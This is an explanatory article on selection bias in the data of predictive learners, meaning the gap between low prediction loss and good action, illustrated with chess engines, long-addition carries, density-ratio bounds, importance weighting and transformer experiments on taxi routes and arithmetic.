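# When learned predictions fail to guide action: selection bias in an agent's data

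## What does it mean to learn by predicting and then act?

A computer system learns by prediction when it predicts a piece of data, compares its prediction with the actual data, and adjusts itself to predict better next time. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the data already contain the answers. Language models learn this way. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting each next word in a large body of text from the words before it. Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that someone had already written that next word, probably years earlier, so the prediction could not change it. Engineers then use such systems as agents, which choose actions that do change what happens next.

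A system can predict its training data very well and still act badly. One reason is selection bias, which occurs when some process filters the data so that cases appear in it more or less often than they do when the system acts. Chess is useful for explaining the basic terms because its rules are fixed, people have recorded millions of games, and researchers have built programs that use those records in several ways.

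### Predictors and log loss

A data stream is the sequence of observations, and sometimes actions, from which a system learns. For a chess program trained on recorded games, the stream consists of positions, moves and results. The history is the record of actions and observations so far, which here means the moves of the current game. How much of the history matters depends on the task. A player looking for the best move needs the board and a few extra facts, such as whether castling is still allowed and whether the position has occurred before. Earlier moves are more useful for predicting what a person will play, because people form plans and carry them out over several moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that a program for predicting human moves improved substantially when it was given the seven previous positions along with the current one. Providing 31 previous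 positions brought no significant further gain.

A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given everything before it. In chess, the symbol can be a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network predictor that outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves.

The usual measure of a predictor's error is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. Suppose a predictor gives probability 1/2 to White opening with the king's pawn, 1/4 to the queen's pawn and 1/64 to an unusual knight move. The loss is 1 bit if White plays the king's pawn, 2 bits if White plays the queen's pawn and 6 bits if White plays the knight move. The loss is zero if the predictor gave probability 1 to the move played, and infinite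 if it gave that move probability 0.

How low the loss can go depends on the stream. If half of the recorded players open with the king's pawn and half with the queen's pawn, a predictor that gives 1/2 to each has a loss of 1 bit per game, and without further information no predictor can average less. A predictor that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, an average of 1.74. Accuracy has a similar ceiling. The largest model in Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 family predicted the human player's move in 57.1% of test positions, the best result to date when they published it. Two people in the same position often play differently, so the remaining 42.9% is not a measure of the model's ignorance of chess.

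### Two ways to turn a predictor into an agent

A policy is a rule that, given the history so far, chooses an action or assigns a probability to each action. A predictor does not choose actions by itself, but a programmer can build a policy from it in two main ways.

One way to use predictions to act is imitation, which means doing what the model predicts a capable actor would do. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves. The programmer feeds in the current position and has the program play either the most probable move or one drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities.

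The same predictor can yield policies of very different strength, depending on how moves are chosen from its probabilities. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, worked with a network that Monroe and colleagues had trained. In one endgame with a single checkmating move, the network gave that move a probability of 68.7% and gave 26.6% to a check that does not mate, so sampling from these probabilities would miss the checkmate almost a third of the time. Miłosz and colleagues then sharpened the probabilities before sampling, most strongly in positions where the network's own forecast of the result was nearly certain. Without any change to the network, this raised its rating by 361 Elo points in games where all the programs sampled their moves at random. (Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.)

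The other way is planning, which means predicting the outcome of each available action and choosing the action with the best forecast. The program lists the legal moves, works out the position each would produce, predicts its chance of winning from there, and plays the move with the highest chance. In the version that Ruoss and colleagues describe, the prediction is for the side about to move. After the program's own move, that side is the opponent, so the program picks the position with the worst forecast for the opponent. More elaborate planners search a tree of possible continuations many moves ahead.

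Monroe and colleagues compared the two methods on a single network with two outputs, one predicting the move and one predicting the result. Playing the top-ranked move gave a rating of 2374. Trying every legal move and choosing the one with the best predicted result gave 2466, but took about twenty times as much computation per turn. The training games came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns by playing against itself, so here the network imitated a machine rather than people. Ruoss and colleagues tested an older Leela network in the same two ways and obtained 2292 and 2418. When they added tree search, that network reached 2858.

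Planning does better in these figures, but part of such an advantage can come from the data. In a separate experiment with small networks, Ruoss and colleagues found that a planner solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles and an imitator 65.7%. But the planner had learned from a forecast for every legal move in each position, while the imitator had learned from only one best move per position. The researchers suspected that the larger dataset explained the planner's lead, and training both on equal amounts of data largely confirmed this.

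Both methods also depend on whose behaviour is in the record. A program that perfectly predicts a beginner's moves and imitates them plays like a beginner. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first Maia program, which was built to predict the moves of people at many skill levels, including their mistakes. The researchers also tried to predict human moves with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, set to various strengths. The strongest version predicted best even for fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. A program's accuracy at predicting human moves is therefore a poor guide to how well it plays.

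With planning, the dependence on the record is less obvious. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) separates two forecasts for the same position: the expected result if play continues as people play, and the expected result if it continues with the best moves. A network trained on human games learns the first. Imagine a sacrifice that wins if five exact moves follow and loses otherwise. If one recorded player in five found those moves, the forecast for the sacrifice is a 20% chance of winning, and a planner will prefer a quiet move with a 55% chance. The 20% forecast is correct for the people in the record but badly wrong for an agent that would find all five moves. The agent acts as if someone less competent were going to choose its later actions, a mismatch that Douglas and colleagues named predictor-policy incoherence.

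Outside chess, designers can keep prediction and choice in separate parts of one system. Byrnes describes an agent in which one component learns a model of the world purely from prediction errors, while other components plan and act. The predictive component makes no decisions itself, but mistakes in its model still affect the agent's behaviour because the plans depend on it.

### Passive and active data

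Data are passive when the learner's choices don't affect them, and active when its actions help determine what data it gets next. A program that trains on an archive of grandmaster games learns from passive data, because it gets the same games no matter what moves it would have played. If the program plays its own games and learns from the positions it reaches, its data are active.

On-policy learning concerns histories that the agent's own policy produces, while off-policy learning concerns histories that other actions would produce. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the difference through chess. Learning on-policy by trial and error is like playing games without a coach. The result reflects the player's own moves, but it comes only once per game and does not show which moves mattered. Learning off-policy from a teacher is like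 watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions that a novice may seldom reach.

Active data can be off-policy. For example, the games a program played last month are active data because its own moves shaped them, but they are off-policy for today's version if training has changed the policy since then.

Sebastian Thrun's 1990s chess program NeuroChess, described in *Learning to Play the Game of Chess*, first learned a model of how games unfold from 120,000 expert games. To learn which positions are good, it then followed a grandmaster game for a random number of moves and finished the game by playing against itself. In one typical setting, about 90% of the training positions still came from expert play. NeuroChess developed a bad habit of moving its queen to the centre of the board in the first three moves, where the opponent can attack it. Thrun traced this to the expert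 games, in which a central queen goes together with winning because grandmasters usually move the queen there only when it is safe. That pattern was sound for predicting the results of grandmaster games but a poor guide to NeuroChess's own moves. A larger share of self-play removed the error, because the training data then included the results of the program's own queen moves, but training took drastically longer.

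A stream can also stop being passive without anyone intending it. Byrnes imagines a predictor that follows share prices while people secretly watch its forecasts. When it forecasts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. They dislike betting on falls, so they do nothing when it forecasts one. Forecasts of a rise therefore come true more often than they otherwise would, and over time the predictor stops forecasting falls. Its error on the stream goes down, even though its model of the market has become less accurate. Byrnes prefers to fix this by including the purchases in the data, so that the predictor can learn why the price rose.

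### What prediction error says about behaviour

The central question is what we can infer about an agent's behaviour when the predictor it is built from has low error on a data stream. This question arises even for idealised predictors with unlimited computing power, such as Solomonoff induction, which combines all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Better prediction often leads to better action. When Ruoss and colleagues enlarged their network from 9 million to 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its puzzle score improved and its tournament rating rose from 2025 to 2299. The positions in their archive came from 10 million games between people, but Stockfish, a strong chess program, evaluated them. The network therefore learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions that people reach.

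Miłosz and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a different selection of data. They took the network rated 2374 and trained it further on the solutions to chess puzzles, positions where a precise sequence of moves wins. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on 100,000 puzzles it had not trained on, so it had not merely memorised answers. In ordinary play, however, its rating fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original network it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. The result comes from one training run, but the fall is far larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall to the choice of positions, because puzzles are a fixed outside collection, while a whole game consists of positions that the program's own moves bring about.

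Douglas and colleagues argue that the failures they study come from the structure of the data, so a larger model trained on more data of the same kind would reproduce them. In their formal setting, however, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the failures in the limit.

Selection enters a data stream from three main sources. First, hard cases, which the simple pattern that suffices for most of the data gets wrong or leaves undecided, are often rare. Mistakes on them therefore add little to the average loss, but how much they harm the agent's actions depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more often a case occurs when acting than in the training data. Second, other people chose the recorded actions, often for reasons that the record leaves out, as with the grandmasters and their queens. Third, an agent's own choices filter what it observes, because it can't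 learn from the result of a move it never tries.

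## How can a predictor be right on average and wrong where it must act?

The harm that rare hard cases can do is easy to calculate in long addition, because the rules are fixed and every probability follows from counting digits.

### An addition rule that almost always works

Suppose the data stream consists of pairs of long random numbers, each pair followed by its sum. All ten digits are equally likely in every place. To predict one digit of the sum, a predictor needs the two digits in that column and the carry from the column to its right, which is 0 or 1. The column to the right always produces a carry if its two digits sum to 10 or more, and never does if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to exactly 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one, so the answer depends on the next column to the right.

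The full rule is to keep moving right until a column's digits sum to something other than 9. A simpler predictor checks only the next three columns. When it predicts the first digit of a sum, it cannot distinguish 32,568 + 47,431 from 32,568 + 47,435, because the two problems differ only in the fourth column to the right. The sums are 79,999 and 80,003, so the correct first digits are 7 and 8.

Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so a column does so with probability 0.1, and three neighbouring columns all do so with probability 0.001. When all three do, the carry depends on columns that the predictor ignores. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives a formula for how often those columns produce a carry. For two random numbers, the chance of a carry out of the jth column from the right is (1 − 10^−j)/2, which is 45% for the rightmost column, 49.5%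 for the next, and approaches 50% further left. The simpler predictor therefore can't do better than giving probability 1/2 to each of the two possible digits.

That forecast costs 1 bit of log loss at one position in 1,000 and nothing elsewhere, an average of 0.001 bits per digit. If the predictor has to name a digit, it is wrong at half of the undecided positions, which gives an error rate of 0.05%. Predictors that check fewer columns do worse by factors of ten:

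| Columns checked to the right | Positions with an undecided carry | Average log loss, bits per digit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| as many as necessary | none | 0 | 0% |

Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault. A test on 1,000 digits from separate random sums would find no errors about 61% of the time.

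Now suppose an agent uses the three-column predictor in a task where every digit it must supply has three or more nines to its right. The carry is undecided every time, and the agent is wrong half the time. The predictor's probabilities are still accurate, since it gives each digit a 50% chance and each turns out correct half the time. They are just no help in choosing a digit. (Trained models vary in this respect: Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found language models that add as if they checked only one column ahead, while *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small networks that resolve carries across several.)

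Engineers have built the same shortcut into hardware. *Variable latency speculative addition* (2008) presents a circuit that adds binary numbers very fast but gets a small fraction of the sums wrong, because each digit of the result depends only on a fixed number of digits to its right. A second version corrects these errors. It detects longer chains of columns that pass a carry along, and takes an extra clock cycle to finish the sum when it finds one.

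The design saves time only if long chains are rare. *A New Speculative Addition Architecture Suitable for Two's Complement Operations* (Cilardo, 2009) recorded the numbers that real encryption programs add and found that long chains were "far from rare". One cause is subtraction, which computers carry out by adding a negative number. In the usual binary code, a small negative number starts with a long string of ones and a small positive number with a long string of zeros. When the two are added, every column that pairs a one with a zero passes along any carry it receives.

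With 128-bit numbers, the adder that Cilardo tested needed an extra cycle whenever a chain reached 12 columns. Random bits produce such a chain in about 1.4% of additions, and at that rate the adder would have been about 17% faster than a standard one. In two of the encryption programs it was 8% slower, and the reported timings imply that about three in ten additions needed the extra cycle. The circuit detects these additions, so the unrepresentative data only slowed it down, whereas a predictor without such a check would have given wrong answers.

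### From average loss to loss when acting

The addition example is an instance of a general bound. Let p(x) be how often a case x occurs in the data and q(x) how often it occurs when the agent acts. The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If ℓ(x) is the predictor's loss on case x, and is never negative, then

average loss when acting = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x) ≤ (largest w) × Σ p(x) ℓ(x).

The last sum is the average loss on the data, so the loss when acting is at most the largest density ratio times the loss on the data. Recent work such as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also starts from the middle step, which rewrites the loss when acting as a weighted average over the data.

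In the addition example, undecided carries make up 1 position in 1,000 in the data and every position in the task, so the largest ratio is 1,000. The bound on the error rate is therefore 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, and the bound on log loss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 bit. The agent's error rate and log loss exactly equal these bounds because all of the predictor's loss falls on the cases whose frequency rises the most. If the task had contained extra sums without nines, the predictor's error rate would have gone down.

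When the ratio is small, the bound keeps the error rate from rising much. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes a mild shift that can at most double the error rate, so a predictor with a low enough error rate may do better by answering every question than by declining the unfamiliar ones. The bound is too loose to be useful when the ratio is very large. In a task where every digit has ten nines to its right, the ratio is at least 10 billion and the bound on the error rate is in the millions, although the three-column predictor is still wrong only half the time.

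A single extreme case can make the largest ratio enormous even if the agent hardly ever meets it. A second bound avoids this by using averages over the data. It says the loss when acting is at most the square root of the product of the mean squared ratio and the mean squared loss. For the addition example, this gives the square root of 1,000 × 0.0005, or about 0.71. That is looser than 0.5, but the second bound can be finite even when the ratio has no maximum. The bound then depends on how common very large ratios are. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) likewise concludes that this tail of the ratio is crucial to whether low loss carries over from one setting to another.

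The ratio is infinite for a case that occurs when acting but never in the data. Suppose the training data excludes every position with three nines to its right. The full rule and a rule that says "after three nines, never carry" both have zero loss on the data, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) likewise notes that when training and test data do not overlap at all, training provides no useful information about the test cases without further assumptions.

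One solution is to let the predictor decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, a method that needs no assumption about how the training and test cases are related. It uses labelled training cases and unlabelled test cases to find a predictor that makes few errors on the test cases and rarely declines on ordinary ones. A three-column predictor that declined whenever it found three nines would decline 0.1% of random positions and never make a mistake. In the task made up entirely of such positions, it would decline every time, avoiding errors but completing no sums.

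### Why training can miss a rare rule

Moving from the three-column rule to the full rule lowers the average loss by only 0.001 bits per digit. Learning to check the first column lowers it by 0.9 bits, 900 times as much. Training to reduce the average loss therefore favors learning the first-column check much more strongly than learning the full rule.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, treat a neural network as a collection of reusable computations that it acquires one at a time. Under their approximate law, the time to acquire a computation is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by the share of examples that require it. A computation that only 1 in 1,000 examples requires therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to acquire as an equally difficult one that every example requires.

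They tested how a task's frequency affected learning, using 64 equally complex tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. It mostly learned the frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. It learned each task rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the sudden drops came at different times. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly even when a network has not begun to solve some rare task.

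A network that can already carry across one column might need only a small change to carry across four, and would then learn the full rule much sooner than the frequency of long carries would suggest. But the mix of data also affects whether a network builds on what it has already learned. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used tasks that could be solved by extending the answer to a simpler task. When the extended tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they came up five times as often, it learned most of the extended tasks directly, in a way that suggested shortcuts.

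Limited capacity can keep a network from learning something rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the data, so a small network runs out of capacity before it learns the rare ones. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a threshold effect when they mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether language models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts when biographies made up a quarter of the training text or less. Its accuracy began to climb once their share passed 30%.

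Longer training did not help. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each one about 3,000 times. They compare this to packing a knapsack, because the model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever reduces the average loss most, which here was the web text. Larger models had lower thresholds. The comparison with addition is imperfect because biographies are separate facts, whereas a carrying rule covers any number of sums. However, the researchers found a similar threshold when the rare material was a calculation, the slope of a line through two points.

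Limited data has a different effect. A record of 1,000 independent positions has a 37% chance of containing no undecided carry, and going through it again does not add one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly assumes that model size limits which rare skills a language model learns when data are plentiful, but that repeated passes over the same text create no new skills when data are scarce.

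Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model predicts well where it must act, because the mean can be low even when the model does badly in the tail. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared average loss with a measure of the tail, the probability that the model gives far too little weight to a correct prediction. They trained models on problems about graphs, let each model make many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The tail measure predicted success better than average loss when the number of attempts was large, and it sometimes got worse during training while average loss kept improving. In their theory, training on log loss tends to improve the tail measure too, and can do so faster than it improves the average. But that result concerns rare cases within the training distribution, and they see little hope for a task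 that the data barely cover.

### A learner that does find the full rule

A learner can still discover a rare rule from ordinary data. Suppose it compares how well the three-column rule and the full rule predict the entire record. In 10,000 independent positions, it can expect about ten undecided carries. The full rule gives probability 1 to all ten correct digits, while the three-column rule gives them a joint probability of 1 in 1,024. After 20,000 positions, the odds favor the full rule by about a million to one. The average advantage per digit is tiny, but it accumulates over the record. Once the learner has settled on the full rule, it can also handle runs of nines far longer than any in its data.

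Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. For a broad range of such models, choosing the parameters that best fit the training data is the best possible strategy for new inputs, up to a constant factor, even if the density ratio has no maximum. The extra loss on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. It shrinks slowly if the training data contain little information about the parameters that matter most for the new inputs.

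Ge and colleagues argue that the result is increasingly relevant because large models are flexible enough to represent almost any true relationship. But a model that can represent a rule may not learn it. Their proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which training finds, and that the training data determine every parameter. Large neural networks generally meet neither condition. Many parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, and some may give different answers on a long run of nines.

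### When selection depends on the outcome

So far the selection has affected only which sums appear. The correct answer to each sum is the same in the data and in the task. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of the inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given the input does not.

Selection that depends on outcomes does a different kind of damage, because it can change the expected loss on a given input. Suppose a clerk stores each position of each sum as a separate record, and deletes every record in which a carry arrived across three nines because it is tedious to check. In the remaining records, three nines never bring a carry, so a predictor that uses only three columns learns to predict "no carry" for them with certainty and has zero loss on the data. In the task, that prediction is wrong half the time, and its log loss is infinite. The density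 ratio of the inputs is only about 2,000, and multiplying it by the zero loss on the data gives a bound of zero. The bound fails because it assumes that the expected loss on a given input is the same in the data and in the task.

Whether selection depends on outcomes can depend on the predictor's inputs. For a predictor that uses all the columns, the clerk's deletions are selection on inputs, because the columns fully determine the carry. In general, the true probabilities can be recovered without additional data or assumptions only if, once the input is known, whether a case enters the data does not depend on the outcome. *Selection Induced Collider Bias* (McMilin, 2022) takes this condition from earlier work on causal inference.

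McMilin looked for this kind of selection in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s. Each test sentence described someone as a teenager or an adult in a certain year or country, with the pronoun left blank. Nothing in the sentences indicated the person's gender, yet the models' probabilities for "he" and "she" shifted with the year and the country. McMilin argues that gender, time and place together influenced who got written about, so they are correlated in the text even where they are unrelated in the world. The shifts are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others.

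The forum post *Categorizing Selection Effects* gives the example of warplanes that return from battle with bullet holes. Planes hit in critical places crash, so the planes that return have few holes where a hit is most dangerous. According to the post, more data from a biased process only strengthens the wrong conclusion. This is true of the planes and of the three-column predictor after the clerk's deletions, but a well-specified learner facing covariate shift does improve with more data. Records of people's choices can mislead in a similar way to the planes when a confounder, a hidden factor, influenced both the action and its result.

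### Importance weighting

The classical correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which Shimodaira analysed in 2000. It multiplies the loss on each training example by that example's density ratio, so that cases count according to how often they will occur when the agent acts. With the right weights, the expected weighted loss on the training data equals the expected loss when the agent acts.

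Ge and colleagues show that weighting helps mainly when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is exactly right. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and weighting moves them to cases that matter less. A well-specified model does better without weighting. Weighting also cannot give a model an ability it lacks. For example, a predictor limited to three columns will assign a probability of 1/2 to a carry after three nines, however much weight those cases get.

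The main drawback of weighting is variance. In the addition example, undecided positions get a weight of 1,000 and all others get 0, so about ten positions in a record of 10,000 determine the result. Estimating the agent's error rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200,000 positions from the ordinary data, but 100 from the task.

The variance can even be infinite. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives an example with two bell curves, where the weights have infinite variance if the inputs the agent meets when acting have more than twice the variance of the training inputs. In practice, one example is then likely to get an enormous weight and the rest almost none. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, describes simple cases where the method fails and proves that it works with weights of unlimited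 size as long as their average square is finite.

The designer also has to know the weights. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that much of the theory assumes the ratio either has a maximum or is known exactly, and that both assumptions often fail in practice. They prove that a method that estimates ratios with no maximum from samples can still work well. But errors in the weights carry over to the result. If a designer sets the weight of undecided carries at 500 instead of 1,000, the estimated error rate for the task is 25% instead of 50%.

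Weighting cannot correct for cases missing from the data, because there are no examples to weight. If 30% of the cases an agent meets never occur in its data, the weighted loss counts them as if the predictor had got them all right. Exact weights would show the gap, because they would average 0.7 instead of 1, but a method that forces its estimated weights to average 1 hides it.

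## What do trained sequence models do in cases that were rare in their data?

The three-column predictor fails on runs of nines because it doesn't use the columns that determine the carry. When a trained network fails on an unusual case, the cause is harder to identify. The case may have been rare or missing in the training data, the network may have trained too briefly, or the training task may never have required the right rule. Experiments on taxi routes, arithmetic and the board game Go help separate these causes.

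### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give driving directions in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, written as compass directions. The transformers learned only to predict the next item in a sequence and were not given a map.

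The researchers made three datasets of routes. The first contained shortest paths. The second contained "noisy" shortest paths, found after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. After training, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes between new pairs of points were valid, meaning that they followed real streets to the destination. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible.

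Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of the network's routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
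| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-path dataset average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn forces at least one detour on about a third of them. Roughly a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

The random-walk network probably coped better with detours because its training data often included wrong turns. A shortest path never includes one, so a network trained only on shortest paths has no examples of how to continue after a wrong turn. Size does not seem to be the main cause, although the random-walk dataset was about 31 times as large as the shortest-path dataset and its network had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. The noisy shortest-path network also had 1.5 billion parameters and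 trained on about 11 times as many routes as the shortest-path network, yet it coped no better with detours. The researchers saw a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Testing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether the networks had learned the street map. A common test checks whether the predicted next turn is legal, and all three networks passed it nearly 100% of the time. But this test can be very easy to pass. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns and may choose any column that is not full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

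Two further tests therefore covered longer continuations. The first used pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The random-walk network treated the continuations alike in only half of the cases, and the shortest-path network in a tenth. The second test used pairs of routes that ended in different situations, and checked whether the network accepted a continuation only after the route where it was legal. The random-walk network did this almost perfectly, but the shortest-path network found only 20% of the continuations that distinguish such pairs.

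Finally, the researchers drew the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route could not be explained without one. The random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and inserted random errors at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

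Later work has changed that conclusion for the random-walk network. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that training had not levelled off after one pass through the data. With six passes, 85% of routes stayed valid when random detours came at 75% of turns, compared with 74% in the original study. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%, as did training it to predict several turns ahead. The data were the same random walks throughout, so part of the original failure came from how the network was trained.

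Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk network and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses the map, they took 200 cases and changed the internal signal for the taxi's position to that of another intersection near the destination. The network then chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with none without the change.

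Most of the network's illegal turns happened because it misidentified its position on this map. The internal signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger. The network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The signal for the true position was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary training rides but 5.4% of the rides that tested the map, a density ratio of 54. Detours that force the least likely turn also make such situations more common, because that turn almost always leads away from the destination.

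When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under these harsher detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak signal explains only part of those failures. More parameters did not help, since a smaller network trained on random walks succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides. The researchers suggest adding more long, distant rides to the training data.

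Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in a network trained on plain shortest paths and 17.1% in one trained on noisy shortest paths. These networks had mostly not learned the map, because predicting their data required little knowledge of it. The random-walk network, by contrast, had learned the map but used it unreliably in rare situations.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

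Rarity does not explain every failure of this kind. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, a test of how a trained network generalises from a small amount of new data. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the arrangement of discs on a board. They train the network a little further on each task and compare its answers on new inputs. A network that has learned to track the state should give the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and often different answers to inputs in different states.

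In their main experiment, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a solar system. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same method recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had the true masses, distances and velocities as inputs.

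The solar systems in the test were not unusual, so rare cases cannot be the main problem. A more likely cause is the original training task, which rewarded accurate predictions of position and never required the network to work out a force. The Othello results support this. Networks that predicted Othello moves were then trained to reconstruct the whole board. Their reconstructions were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Information about which moves are legal is enough to predict a legal move, but not to determine other facts about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

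The probe is limited because it measures only a network's outputs after further training. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also grouped intersections by their legal turns, yet it had an accurate map. The grouping even reduced the damage from errors, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns still makes a legal turn. A poor result on the probe therefore shows that a network does not readily use the true state for a new task, but it may still represent that state internally.

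### Long carries and longer numbers

A test on random sums contains few long carries, as the calculation for runs of nines showed. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a test with at least 500 sums for every length of carry chain up to 20 columns. The transformers first trained on sums of up to 10 digits. Over ten more rounds, they trained on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits, so they never saw a chain of 20 carries. Transformers that wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, were almost perfect at every chain length. The accuracy of those that wrote answers in the usual order dropped to 80% when a carry ran across all 20 columns.

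The order matters because the network writes one digit at a time. If it starts with the units, each digit depends only on the current column and the carry from the column before. When it starts on the left instead, it may have to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. Long chains were rare in the training data in both cases, but writing backwards let the network handle them by repeating a step that was part of every training sum.

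*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives evidence that arithmetic is hard to learn because of carries, and not just because of the length of the numbers. The transformers in this study learned a calculation that includes multiplying a number by 3 and adding 1, with numbers written in different bases. In base 8, multiplying the digit 5 by 3 gives 15 in decimal, which is one less than 2 × 8, so an incoming carry of 1 changes the outgoing carry from 1 to 2. A chain can form in which each carry depends on the one before it, as with nines in decimal addition. In bases divisible by 3, such as 6 and 12, an incoming carry never changes the outgoing one, so no chain can form.

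The networks needed more training numbers in bases where carries depend on one another, but the length of the written numbers had no consistent effect. When the researchers replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy also fell as the longest run of digits that could pass on a carry grew. Longer runs are rarer and harder to compute, so this result does not show how much of the fall is due to rarity.

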